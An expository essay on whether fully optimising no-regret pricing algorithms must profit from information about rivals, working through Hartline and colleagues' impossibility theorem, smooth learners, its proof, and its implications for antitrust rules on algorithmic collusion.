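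The result holds approximately when the learning rate falls over time, as it does in versions that don't need to know the number of rounds in advance. Guzmán and colleagues showed that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the total external regret of the standard version lies between $-\tfrac12\sqrt{T\ln k}$ and $\sqrt{T\ln k}$. For $k = 15$ prices and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the regret per round is between −0.8 and 1.6 per cent of the largest possible payoff. Two sellers who both use Multiplicative Weights therefore gain almost nothing from information about each other, even if their prices move together closely.

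This property can be useful. Guzmán and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Blum, Gunasekar, Lykouris and Srebro for combining the predictions of several experts without favouring one group of people over another. The method runs a separate copy of Multiplicative Weights for each group. Each copy does about as well as the best expert on its group, and not much better, so if every expert is equally accurate for all groups, the combined predictions are too, at least approximately. An algorithm that could greatly outperform the best expert might do so for one group but not another. Hartline and colleagues note that the method would fail if it also had to have vanishing swap regret.

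In a game with two actions, the two requirements do not conflict. Deng and colleagues point out that a learner's gain from exchanging its two actions is the sum of its gains from replacing the first with the second and the second with the first. Each of these replacements amounts to always playing one action, so if external regret vanishes, swap regret vanishes too. Multiplicative Weights therefore optimises fully in a two-action game and still gains nothing from information. The impossibility theorem can apply only when the optimising player has at least three actions, as in the two-state example that Hartline and colleagues use to introduce their proof.

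With three or more actions, a firm has good reason to prefer vanishing swap regret, because swap regret is profit it could have found in its own data. Suitable algorithms already exist, but Blum and Mansour's method can weaken the regret guarantee by up to a factor of $k$, so a seller with many prices may have to wait much longer before the guarantee is useful. Many firms also use simpler pricing software that may not meet even the weaker requirement.

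The theorem does not mean that a regulator who banned valuable information would ban all learning with a regret guarantee, because sellers could still use algorithms like Multiplicative Weights, which do about as well as the best fixed price and no better. But the ban would rule out guaranteeing vanishing swap regret in every market, and it would not ensure competitive prices, as A's manipulation of B shows.

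### Smooth learners

The theorem's other assumption is about how the opponent adapts. Hartline and colleagues define it with a very simple problem, in which one action always pays 0 and the other always pays a small amount $\delta$. Let $w_t$ be the probability that the learner plays the worse action in round $t$. The algorithm is a smooth learner if, for every horizon $T$, there is some $\delta$ for which

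- $w_t$ never rises, leaving aside a share of the rounds that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows; and
- the learner plays the worse action substantially more often in the first half of the game than in the second:

$$\sum_{t\le T/2}\bigl(w_t-w_{t+T/2}\bigr)\;\ge\;cT,$$

where $w_{t+T/2}$ is the same probability half a game later and $c$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $T$. The payoff gap $\delta$ can depend on the horizon, and in longer games it is usually smaller. With a suitable gap, the learner spends the whole game moving toward the better action.

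Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader shows how this works. In each round, the algorithm adds a random bonus to every action's total payoff so far and plays the action with the highest sum. Suppose the bonuses follow an exponential distribution with rate $\eta$, so that they average $1/\eta$. By round $t$, the better action is ahead by $\delta(t-1)$. The algorithm plays the worse action only if that action's bonus is larger by at least this much, which has probability

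$$w_t=\tfrac12\,e^{-\eta\delta(t-1)}.$$

Choosing $\delta=1/(\eta T)$ turns this into $\tfrac12e^{-(t-1)/T}$, which falls steadily from 0.50 in the first round to 0.30 halfway through and 0.18 at the end. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner plays the worse action about 1,967 times in the first half and 1,193 times in the second. The difference is about 7.7 per cent of all rounds, and this percentage stays nearly the same for longer games. With $\eta=0.01$, the payoff gap in this example is also 0.01.

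Hartline and colleagues proved that Multiplicative Weights is a smooth learner too. When two actions' payoffs differ by $2/(\eta T)$ per round, its probability of playing the worse action falls from 0.50 to about 0.27 halfway through and 0.12 at the end. Online Gradient Ascent also qualifies, although it is not mean-based. Each round, it shifts its probabilities a small step toward the actions that have just given higher payoffs.

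The versions of all three algorithms that use Blum and Mansour's method qualify as well. Since these versions have vanishing swap regret, the theorem also covers two fully optimising sellers who use the same software.

Hartline and colleagues argue that algorithms with statistical guarantees generally abandon a slightly worse action gradually, and they doubt that anyone will find a non-smooth learner with good guarantees. This seems too strong, because a close relative of Hart and Mas-Colell's regret-matching is a counterexample. It plays only the actions that would have earned more so far than the learner did, each with probability proportional to the difference. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its external regret is at most $\sqrt{k/T}$ per round, or about 4 per cent for $k = 15$ prices and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds. This is close to the guarantee for Multiplicative Weights.

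In the two-action problem, this algorithm starts by playing each action with equal probability. After one round, only the better action would have earned more than the learner did, so the algorithm plays it in every later round. This happens however small $\delta$ is, because the probabilities depend only on the relative sizes of the regrets. Combined with Blum and Mansour's method, the algorithm has vanishing swap regret and still switches after one round. The theorem therefore does not settle whether two sellers using this algorithm would gain valuable information from each other.

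### Guess-and-verify procedures

Hartline and colleagues discuss another group of procedures that are not smooth, the guess-and-verify procedures of Foster and Young (2003, 2006), Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) and Germano and Lugosi (2007). The players guess mixed strategies, check whether the guesses form a Nash equilibrium, and guess again if they do not. A new guess can be completely different from the old one, so behaviour can change abruptly. No player needs to know the whole game for the check, because each can tell from its own payoffs whether another strategy would earn it more.

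These procedures reach an exact or approximate Nash equilibrium in finite time, either with probability one or with high probability. The value of information in a Nash equilibrium is zero, so players who use these procedures can learn to play without valuable information if they have enough time.

The time they need can grow exponentially with the size of the game, partly because all the players have to guess well at the same time. If each of two sellers had a one in a thousand chance of guessing its part of an equilibrium closely enough, they would need a million joint guesses on average, and each guess could take many rounds to check. Even with one round per guess, sellers who set one price a day would need more than 2,700 years.

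A cleverer way of guessing is unlikely to solve this problem for games in general. If a guessing procedure always reached a Nash equilibrium quickly, anyone who knew the payoffs could simulate the players and so find Nash equilibria efficiently, which is impossible under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

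## The proof that full optimisation creates valuable information

Hartline and colleagues proved that no fully optimising learner, meaning an algorithm with vanishing swap regret against every opponent, can avoid valuable information in every game whatever its opponent does. They also proved that the problem remains when the opponent is a smooth learner, meaning a learning algorithm that abandons a slightly worse action gradually.

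### The theorem and its corollaries

In an information-value-free equilibrium, neither player has swap regret or a positive value of information. The theorem measures how far a record of play $\tau$ in a game $G$ is from meeting these conditions, using the largest violation by any player $i$:

$$d_G(\tau)=\max_i\,\max\{\text{swap regret of player } i,\;V_i(\tau),\;0\}.$$

Take any algorithm that has vanishing swap regret against every smooth learner, and let it play against a smooth learner. The theorem states that there is a constant $c>0$, which depends on how the smooth learner adapts, and a game $G_T$ for every horizon $T$, such that when the two algorithms play $G_T$ for $T$ rounds, their record $\tau_T$ satisfies

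$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} d_{G_T}(\tau_T)\ge c.$$

The learners' distance from the equilibrium does not shrink to zero as the horizon grows. A positive distance could also mean that one of the learners has swap regret, but the proof shows that the optimising learner earns more than any fixed action would have. Each horizon has its own game, so the theorem does not imply that the learners would keep missing the equilibrium if they played one of these games for longer.

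The first corollary concerns a learner acting alone. There is a single game in which, for any horizon, no algorithm can both have vanishing swap regret against every opponent and avoid valuable information against every opponent.

The second corollary is that, under the theorem's assumptions, the record $\tau_T$ is not a $c$-Nash equilibrium of $G_T$ once $T$ is large enough. In a $c$-Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and neither can gain more than $c$ by changing only their own strategy. The corollary follows from the theorem because every $c$-Nash equilibrium is within a distance $c$ of being information-value-free.

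### A learner facing a sudden switch

Hartline and colleagues introduce the proof with a learner that has three actions and faces an environment with two states. The environment stays in one state for the first half of the game and in the other for the second half. With 1,000 rounds, the payoffs are:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff in each of rounds 1–500 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
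| Payoff in each of rounds 501–1,000 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total from playing it throughout | −250 | 0 | 0 |

No fixed action earns more than 0, but a learner that guarantees zero swap regret must earn at least 250.

1. It plays action 1 in all of the first 500 rounds and earns 250. The learner does not know that a switch is coming. If the first state lasted for the whole game, any round spent on another action would add to its swap regret.
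2. It plays action 1 in at most 250 of the last 500 rounds. If it does so $t$ times, action 1 earns it $250-t$ over the whole game. Action 3 would have earned 0 in the same rounds, so the learner has swap regret unless $t\le 250$.
3. It never plays action 3. It could do so only after the switch, when action 2 pays 1 more. The learner therefore plays action 2 in the remaining $500-t$ rounds and earns 1 in each.

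Its total is $250-t+(500-t)=750-2t$, which is at least 250. The value of information is therefore at least 0.25 per round.

Real learners need time to find the best action, so their swap regret is small but not zero. If an algorithm guarantees swap regret of at most $r$ per round, the same steps show that the value of information is at least $1/4-6r$. With $r=0.01$, the learner still gains at least 0.19 per round.

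Someone who knew the whole sequence in advance could avoid both swap regret and valuable information by playing action 3 throughout. This earns 0, and no substitute would have earned more. Hartline and colleagues point out that the best fixed action in hindsight always satisfies both conditions. A learner cannot rely on this, because action 1 is clearly better for the first 500 rounds and the learner cannot know that this will change.

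The example also establishes the first corollary. The two states can be an opponent's two actions, and the argument works for any horizon with the same payoffs.

### Multiplicative Weights on the same sequence

Hartline and colleagues do not run Multiplicative Weights on this sequence, but the result is easy to calculate. The algorithm mostly plays the action with the highest total so far. If we idealise it slightly and suppose that it always does, it compares as follows with a fully optimising learner that leaves action 1 as late as it can:

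| | Multiplicative Weights | Fully optimising learner |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–500 | action 1, earns 250 | action 1, earns 250 |
| Rounds 501–750 | action 1, loses 250 | action 1, loses 250 |
| Rounds 751–1,000 | action 3, earns 0 | action 2, earns 250 |
| Total | 0 | 250 |
| Value of information per round | 0 | 0.25 |
| Swap regret per round | 0.25 | 0 |

The two learners behave identically for 750 rounds. At that point, the totals for actions 1, 2 and 3 are 0, −250 and 0. Action 1 is losing 1 per round, so Multiplicative Weights moves to action 3. Action 2 is now the best choice, but its total does not catch up until the last round.

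A signal can add at most swap regret minus external regret, which is 0.25 per round for both learners. Both learners' actions therefore reveal equally valuable information about the state, but only the fully optimising learner profits from it. The figure for Multiplicative Weights is zero and could not be higher, because with a fixed learning rate the algorithm never earns more than the best fixed action, as Guzmán and colleagues discuss. Without the idealisation, the algorithm would shift between actions gradually and end slightly below zero.

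Hartline explains why the two kinds of learner behave differently. Multiplicative Weights compares totals for the whole game, including the first 500 rounds, when action 2 did badly. A learner with vanishing swap regret keeps separate totals for the rounds in which it played each action. When it moves to action 3, the totals for those rounds start at zero, so action 2 is ahead almost immediately and the learner hardly stays on action 3.

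Hartline gives this explanation in a discussion of manipulation, and the payoffs come from the same source. They are the learner's payoffs in a game Deng and colleagues designed, except that action 1's payoff there is only slightly above 0 in the first state. The opponent profits in that game because a mean-based learner, such as Multiplicative Weights, spends most of the second half on action 3. Separate totals protect a learner from this manipulation, but they also make it earn more than any fixed action.

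Other demanding guarantees have the same effect. Shifting regret compares a learner with the best sequence of actions that changes only a limited number of times. In the two-state example, a sequence with one change earns 250 + 500 = 750, so a learner with small shifting regret must earn nearly that much. Algorithms with small shifting regret adapt better to change than Multiplicative Weights, but *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) proved that they cannot replace it in the method described earlier for treating groups of people equally.

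### Replacing the switch with a learner

The two-state example does not show whether valuable information would arise if the opponent were also learning. Its environment is not a learner, and perhaps no learner would change as abruptly as it does at the halfway point. In the full proof, Hartline and colleagues replace this abrupt change with the gradual drift of a smooth learner.

The smooth learner is the row player and chooses between U and D. The fully optimising learner is the column player and chooses between L, M and R. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's:

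| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | $0,\;\;1-\bar w-\beta$ | $0,\;\;\bar w-1$ | $0,\;\;0$ |
| D | $\delta,\;\;-\bar w-\beta$ | $\delta,\;\;\bar w$ | $\delta,\;\;0$ |

The row player earns 0 from U and a tiny amount $\delta$ from D, whatever the column player does. It therefore faces the two-action problem that defines a smooth learner. Let $w_t$ be the probability that it plays U in round $t$, and let $\bar w$ be the average of $w_t$ over the game. These probabilities do not depend on the column player's payoffs, so those payoffs can be defined in terms of them without circularity.

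The other number in the table, $\beta$, measures how much the row player drifts:

$$\beta=\frac{1}{4T}\sum_{t:\,w_t>\bar w}(w_t-\bar w).$$

A smooth learner plays U substantially more often in the first half of the game than in the second, so $\beta$ does not shrink to zero as the horizon grows.

In round $t$, the column player's payoff is on average $w_t-\bar w-\beta$ from L, $\bar w-w_t$ from M, and 0 from R. L is profitable when the row player plays U more often than its average by more than $\beta$, and M is profitable when the row player plays U less often than its average. The proof divides the game into two periods. The first ends with the last round in which $w_t$ is above $\bar w+\beta$, ignoring the vanishing share of rounds in which a smooth learner may behave irregularly.

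Suppose the row player uses Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for 10,000 rounds, with the gap that makes its probability of playing U fall from 0.50 to 0.18. Then $\bar w$ is about 0.316 and $\beta$ about 0.0097. The first period lasts for about 4,280 rounds, and the column player's actions would earn approximately:

| | First period | Second period | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| L throughout | 347 | −444 | −97 |
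| M throughout | −388 | 388 | 0 |
| R throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the same pattern as in the two-state example, with L, M and R in place of actions 1, 2 and 3. One action is best early and another is best late, but no fixed action earns more than 0 overall.

The row player gains nothing from information in this game, because always playing D would have earned it at least as much. It also does not respond to the column player. The proof therefore shows that a fully optimising learner profits from its opponent's learning, but not that information passes in both directions.

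### Two bounds that contradict each other

Hartline and colleagues suppose that the distance from an information-value-free equilibrium is less than $\beta^2$ and derive a contradiction by showing that the column player would then have to earn both a lot and very little in the first period. All the inequalities below omit terms that become negligible as the horizon grows.

The proof of the lower bound uses a hypothetical row player that stops drifting. In the two-state example, the learner had to play action 1 early because the first state might have lasted. Here, the column player has to do well early because the row player might stop drifting. The hypothetical row player behaves exactly like the real one throughout the first period, then plays U with probability $\bar w+\beta$ in every remaining round. At that probability, L and R both average 0 and M averages $-\beta$, so the column player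 cannot earn anything in the second period. If it earned much less in the first period than L would have earned, it would regret not playing L throughout. Its first-period earnings must therefore be at least about as high as L's, which are at least $3\beta T$.

During the first period, the column player cannot distinguish the hypothetical opponent from the real one, because both behave identically. It must therefore earn at least $3\beta T$ against the real opponent too.

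This argument works only if the hypothetical opponent is also a smooth learner, because the theorem assumes that the column player has vanishing swap regret only against smooth learners. The opponent's probability of playing U never rises, apart from the permitted irregularities, because it stops at a level below all the earlier ones. The opponent also plays U more often in the first half than in the second, about 1,976 times compared with 1,629 in the example with 10,000 rounds. The general proof takes more work when the first period extends past the halfway point, but the difference between the halves is still substantial.

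For the upper bound, write $E_L$ and $E_M$ for what the column player earns from L and M over the whole game, and $N_L$ for the number of rounds in which it plays L. Then:

- $E_L\ge 0$, since otherwise the column player would have gained by replacing L with R.
- In the rounds when the column player played R, M would have earned at most 0, since otherwise it would have gained by replacing R with M.
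- M would have earned 0 over the whole game. In the rounds when the column player played L, M would therefore have earned at least $-E_M$.
- The payoffs of L and M add up to $-\beta$ in every round. In the rounds when the column player played L, M would therefore have earned exactly $-E_L-\beta N_L$.
- $E_L+E_M\le\beta^2T$, because the value of information is less than $\beta^2$ per round and the best fixed action earns 0.

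Together, these give

$$-E_L-\beta N_L\;\ge\;-E_M\;\ge\;E_L-\beta^2T,$$

and therefore $\beta N_L\le\beta^2T-2E_L\le\beta^2T$. The column player plays L in at most $\beta T$ rounds.

L never yields more than 1, and in the first period M yields a negative payoff and R yields zero, so the column player earns at most about $\beta T$ in that period (about 97 in the example). But the lower bound requires it to earn at least $3\beta T$ (292 in the example). The assumption was therefore false, and the distance is at least $\beta^2$, which is only about one ten-thousandth in the example.

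The lower bound requires only that the column player has no external regret, so it also applies to Multiplicative Weights. The upper bound requires vanishing swap regret. Multiplicative Weights would violate the second condition in the list, because it would end the game playing R while M was profitable.

### Easy to compute but not learnable

Anyone who can see this game's payoff table can find an information-value-free equilibrium immediately. D always gives the row player a higher payoff than U, and M is the column player's best response to D. (D, M) is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is information-value-free. In larger games, the linear programs described earlier find an information-value-free equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

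The learners do not have this table. The row player has to learn that D is better, and the gap is so small that this takes the whole game. The column player cannot predict whether the row player will keep drifting, so it has to play well against the current behaviour in case it lasts. A computer that solved the linear programs would avoid this uncertainty by choosing both players' behaviour at once.

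Hartline and colleagues emphasise how unusual it is for an equilibrium to be easy to compute and hard to learn. For the standard concepts, the two tasks are about equally difficult:

| | Computing it from both players' payoffs | Learning it from one's own payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium | efficient | possible, by algorithms with vanishing swap regret |
| Information-value-free equilibrium | efficient | impossible in general for a fully optimising learner and a smooth learner |
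| Nash equilibrium | no efficient general method, under standard assumptions | no efficient general method, under the same assumptions |

Hartline and colleagues leave open whether learners that are not smooth could reach an information-value-free equilibrium in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game. The earlier argument against fast guess-and-verify procedures does not apply to these equilibria, because it relied on the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria.

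They also ask whether a weaker property exists that each learner could guarantee alone, and that would lead to an information-value-free equilibrium if every learner had it. They conjecture that no such property exists.

### An informational obstacle to Nash equilibrium

Economists often use Nash equilibrium to predict how people and firms will behave, and the difficulty of computing it casts doubt on those predictions. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), a common defence is that players will eventually reach equilibrium. The second corollary gives a reason to doubt this defence that doesn't depend on computing power. The game in the proof has only six cells, so finding its Nash equilibrium is trivial. Even if both learners had unlimited time to calculate between rounds, their average play would still miss it by a constant margin.

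Earlier work also found informational obstacles. Much of it concerns uncoupled procedures, in which each player knows their own payoffs but not the other players'. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled dynamics can guarantee that the players' current strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. The 2026 result is stronger in this respect, because average play can converge while the players' strategies keep changing, and so is easier to bring to equilibrium. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) describes another result by Hart and Mas-Colell, that players who do not remember the history of play may be unable to reach a Nash equilibrium, and notes that the obstacle is informational and not a lack of rationality.

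Other researchers have measured how many bits two players must send each other to find an approximate Nash equilibrium when each knows their own payoffs. This number is called the communication complexity. In an uncoupled procedure, the players' actions are their only messages, and one action out of $N$ can carry only about $\log N$ bits. The number of bits therefore determines the number of rounds up to a logarithmic factor. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) credits this observation to Conitzer and Sandholm and to Hart and Mansour.

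*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) used this connection to prove lower bounds on the number of rounds needed. For a certain fixed level of accuracy, two players with $N$ actions each need a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as some power of $N$. With $n$ players who have two actions each, the number grows exponentially with $n$. Players in a Nash equilibrium gain nothing from information about each other, but these results imply that they may have to exchange a lot of information to reach one.

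The communication bounds cover every uncoupled procedure, including guess-and-verify, but they are of little use for small games because they depend on the number of actions or players. Hartline and colleagues' result covers fewer algorithms, but it applies even when one player has only two actions and the other has three.

Any such impossibility result has to exclude players who go straight to a particular Nash equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* points out that this trivial rule always converges. In the game from the proof, these players would play D and M from the first round. Such a row player would not be a smooth learner. A column player who always played M would have no swap regret against the real row player and would gain nothing from information. But it would have large swap regret against the hypothetical opponent who stops drifting, so its algorithm would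 not fully optimise by the theorem's definition.

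## What the worst case shows about ordinary cases

A worst-case result can be true even if the worst case hardly ever occurs. An opponent can force an external regret of 1/2 per round on Follow the Leader, which plays whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. But Hartline notes that this rule is optimal when each round's payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution. He adds that Q-learning with full feedback, which resembles Follow the Leader, does well in simulated markets even though it has no worst-case guarantee.

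The July 2026 theorem is also a worst-case result, because Hartline and colleagues designed the game in their proof to make the learners fail. Several features of that game limit what the theorem implies about ordinary markets.

### A different game for every horizon

The theorem needs a different game for each horizon, because the smooth learner drifts throughout a longer game only if the payoff gap is smaller. For Multiplicative Weights, the gap in the proof is $2/(\eta T)$. The learning rate $\eta$ is usually about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which makes the gap about $2/\sqrt{T}$, so a game four times as long needs a gap about half as large.

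If the gap instead stays at 0.02, a learner with a learning rate of 0.01 drifts throughout a game of 10,000 rounds and plays the worse action in about 28 per cent of them. Over 100 million rounds, with a learning rate of 0.0001, it stops drifting early and plays the worse action in only about 0.35 per cent of rounds. If the column player's payoffs also stay the same, a column player who knew the row player's probabilities in every round could beat the best fixed action by at most 0.0009 per round in the longer game, compared with 0.09 in the shorter one. These figures are not in the paper, but they follow from its formulas.

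The corollary about a learner acting alone uses one game for all horizons, but its opponent switches abruptly instead of learning. Neither the theorem nor the corollary from Hartline and colleagues combines a fixed game with a learning opponent, so they do not settle whether two learners could keep generating valuable information in one game at every horizon. Players with simpler rules can do this. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors variant, players who take turns best-responding beat every fixed action by 2 points a round forever, although their rule has no regret guarantee.

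The changing game matters less in practice because real sellers have limited time. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, used hourly data from five major online retailers and found that the retailers set prices at regular intervals, which differed between firms. A seller that changed its price every hour would need about 14 months for 10,000 rounds and more than 11,000 years for 100 million. A payoff gap of 0.02 is small enough to keep such a seller's algorithm drifting for over a year.

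### Information that flows one way

In the game from the proof, the row player's payoffs depend only on its own actions, so it receives no information about the column player. When two sellers compete, however, each one's price affects the other's sales.

The argument would probably still hold with a slight influence in the other direction. If the column player's action changed $\delta$ by a few per cent, the row player would drift at nearly the same pace and the column player would face nearly the same problem. Information would then pass both ways, but it would still be useless to the row player, who would do best by always playing D.

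Hartline and colleagues conclude that implicit information exchange is inevitable in learning that fully optimises. They prove something narrower, because only the column player gains, even when both players use fully optimising software. A law that prohibited only mutual gains would permit everything that happens in this game.

### The size of the effect

The distance from equilibrium that the theorem guarantees can be tiny. Take the earlier example of a row player who uses Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for 10,000 rounds. The column player's payoffs then range from −0.68 to 0.67. The paper's formulas give the following values, which Hartline and colleagues do not calculate themselves:

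| | Gain per round over the best fixed action |
|---|---|
| Minimum stated in the proof, $\beta^2$ | 0.0001 |
| Minimum implied by the same steps with less slack | 0.004 |
| Fully optimising learner that plays L for as long as it can | 0.009 |
| Player who knows the row player's probabilities in every round | 0.07 |

The second figure is higher because the proof overestimates how often the column player might avoid L. In each of the first 4,280 rounds, L has a higher average payoff than M or R, so a learner that has to match L's total must play L almost all the time. The inequalities in the proof also imply that the learner's total gain is at least $\beta$ times the number of rounds in which it plays L. With $\beta$ at 0.0097, this comes to about 0.004 per round over the whole game. A learner that stays with L until it has lost its earlier profits from L plays it for about 93 per cent of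 the game and gains 0.009 per round.

These gains are much smaller than the 0.25 per round in the two-state example, because the row player drifts only part of the way from one action to the other.

These calculations assume that the column player has no swap regret, whereas real learners have some. The best swap-regret bound that Hartline quotes is $2h\sqrt{(k\ln k)/T}$, where $k$ is the number of actions and $h$ the range of the payoffs. For this game, the bound is about 0.05 per round after 10,000 rounds, which is 500 times the gain of 0.0001 that the proof guarantees. The bound would take about 2.4 billion rounds to fall to the size of that gain. Actual regret may be far below the bound, and the theorem is still correct because it concerns the limit of long horizons. But it does not guarantee that a seller would gain anything noticeable within a year or two.

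### Near-ties between prices

The proof needs an opponent who is almost indifferent between two actions. This is common in pricing, because neighbouring prices usually earn nearly the same profit. Take the standard pricing model with the values Calvano and colleagues chose, and let two sellers choose among fifteen prices from 1.43 to 1.99, in steps of 0.04. If one charges 1.47, the other's best reply is also 1.47. Measured against the largest possible profit on this grid, other prices cost it little:

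| Price charged | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit lost, as a share of the largest possible profit | 0 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.7% |

For 10,000 rounds, the gap in the proof is 1 per cent for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader and 2 per cent for Multiplicative Weights, roughly the differences between prices two or three steps apart. A seller using either algorithm could therefore easily spend a year drifting from one price to a nearby one, and a finer grid would have more pairs of prices this close.

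But the proof also requires one player's best action to depend heavily on which of two actions the other plays, and the best reply changes little between nearby prices. If a rival charges 1.55 instead of 1.47, the best reply rises only from 1.47 to 1.51. If the rival charged each of these prices half the time, a seller who always knew which one was coming would earn only 0.15 per cent of the largest possible profit more than with the best fixed price. If the rival's two prices were instead 1.47 and 1.91, which is close to the monopoly price, the advantage would be about 2 per cent.

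A near-tie in profit between two distant prices could matter more. In the 2025 example where seller A steers seller B to a higher price, B earns almost the same whether it charges 1 or 3 while A charges 1.

When two actions earn a player nearly the same amount, the choice between them hardly matters to that player but can matter greatly to the opponent. Hartline illustrates this with a game between a leader and a follower. The leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the follower plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The follower earns a small $\varepsilon$ if it answers Up with Right, and 0 otherwise. A follower with no regret never plays Left if the leader ever plays Up, so the leader earns nothing. But if the follower tolerates a regret of $r$, the leader can play Up with probability $r/\varepsilon$ while the follower keeps playing Left. With $r=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the leader earns 0.5 per round.

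Prices do not appear in the theorem, and Hartline and colleagues do not estimate how often real markets resemble the game in their proof. Judging by the standard model, the drift seems to be ordinary, but information about it is usually worth little.

### Can one bad case defeat a general rule?

Hartline and colleagues anticipate the objection that their construction may be unrepresentative. They reply that regulators still cannot ban all implicit information exchange, because the ban would also apply in markets where algorithms have to optimise to find competitive prices.

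This reply succeeds against a universal claim. One counterexample, however rare and however small the gain, refutes the claim that every seller can optimise fully in every market without ever profiting from information about its rivals. A law that required sellers in all markets to optimise fully and never profit from such information would be impossible to obey in some cases.

However, a ban is not a universal claim, and the harm it does depends on how often it prevents useful behaviour and how much is lost each time. If the bad cases are rare, a ban could still do more good than harm. In antitrust law, a rule's error cost is the efficient behaviour it deters by accident. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) explains that the law permits firms to coordinate prices merely by watching and matching each other because any rule against it would have such costs, but he argues that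 this justification does not extend to algorithms. Whether he is right depends partly on how large the error costs are, which the theorem does not help to measure.

A ban could also exempt small gains, such as those below 1 per cent of the range of a seller's payoffs. The learner that gains 0.009 per round would then comply, but the learner in the two-state example would not.

The 2025 example, in which A steers B, supports the reply better than the game in the proof does. If B had optimised fully, it would have charged 2 instead of 3 in the second part of the game, and its value of information would have risen from zero to about 0.04 per round, roughly 5 per cent of its profit. A strict ban on valuable information would therefore have stopped B from charging the lower, more profitable price. The market in this example has ordinary customers, but A deliberately manipulates B, unlike a typical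 learner, so the example still does not show that such cases are common.

*Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (2026), a follow-up to the July paper, concludes more cautiously that rules against creating or exchanging valuable information "may also proscribe rationalizable learning". This wording fits the evidence better than the claim that such rules are necessarily counterproductive.

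### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

Other equally general results about learning and pricing also depend heavily on particular assumptions. For example, *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that uncoupled procedures cannot guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem applies to players who adjust their strategies smoothly and continuously, and who can see everyone's current strategies but only their own payoffs. It holds even if every game has only one Nash equilibrium.

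One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action half the time. The proof supposes that some procedure converges in this game and in all games with slightly different payoffs:

1. Move player 1's probability slightly above one half and leave the others where they are. For some small change in player 3's payoffs, this new position is the equilibrium, so everyone must stay there.
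2. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and player 1 cannot see player 3's. Player 1 must therefore also stay put in the original game, where the position is not an equilibrium.
3. The same argument applies to the other two players. After a small disturbance to their own strategy, no player moves back toward one half.

The equilibrium is stable only if every eigenvalue of the matrix that describes movement near it has a negative real part. But the third step makes every entry on the matrix's diagonal zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

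The game that defeats a procedure can depend on the procedure, as the game in the 2026 theorem depends on the horizon. For example, a rule that moved everyone to one half regardless of payoffs would reach the equilibrium of the original game but miss the equilibria of games with slightly different payoffs. But Hart and Mas-Colell need only arbitrarily small changes to one game's payoffs, so no procedure can work for every game in even a tiny range around it.

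Hart and Mas-Colell stress that their result comes from the players' ignorance of each other's payoffs, not from any assumption about rationality. Players who knew all the payoffs could calculate the equilibrium and move toward it. But ignorance alone does not produce the result. Their later article, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players who move randomly and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability one, if the game has one. The 2026 theorem covers learners that randomise and remember everything, but it requires one learner to optimise fully and the other to adapt smoothly.

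Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which coordination must come from either the equilibrium concept or the process of reaching it. The concept of correlated equilibrium already includes coordination, so players can reach it without knowing each other's payoffs. Information-value-free equilibrium also permits some correlation, but the 2026 theorem shows that this is not enough when a fully optimising learner faces a smooth one.

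### Algorithms that can read each other

In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) concluded that pricing algorithms "inevitably" lead to collusion. In his model, two firms each commit to an algorithm that sets the firm's price in response to past prices. From time to time, a firm learns its rival's algorithm and can replace its own.

He introduces the idea with a two-firm market that lasts two days. If both firms charge the high price, each earns 2 per day, and if both charge the low price, each earns 1. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Firm 1's algorithm charges the low price on the first day and copies firm 2's first-day price on the second. Firm 2 knows this. Let $\mu$ be the probability that firm 1 can replace its algorithm before the second day.

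- If firm 2 charges the low price on the first day, it earns at most $1+(1-\mu)\cdot1+\mu\cdot3=2+2\mu$ over both days.
- If it charges the high price on the first day and the low price on the second, it earns at least $0+(1-\mu)\cdot3+\mu\cdot1=3-2\mu$.

Firm 2 therefore charges the high price on the first day whenever $\mu$ is below 1/4. It gives up profit that day because it expects firm 1 to copy the high price the next day. In the full model, customers arrive frequently and firms rarely get to replace their algorithms. After both firms have had a chance to replace theirs, their joint profits stay close to the monopoly level with high probability in every equilibrium.

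*AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a working version of the article by Calvano and colleagues, identifies the crucial assumption that each algorithm can "decode" the other while the other stays unchanged. If a rival could not read a firm's algorithm, the firm could not show in advance that it would reward a high price.

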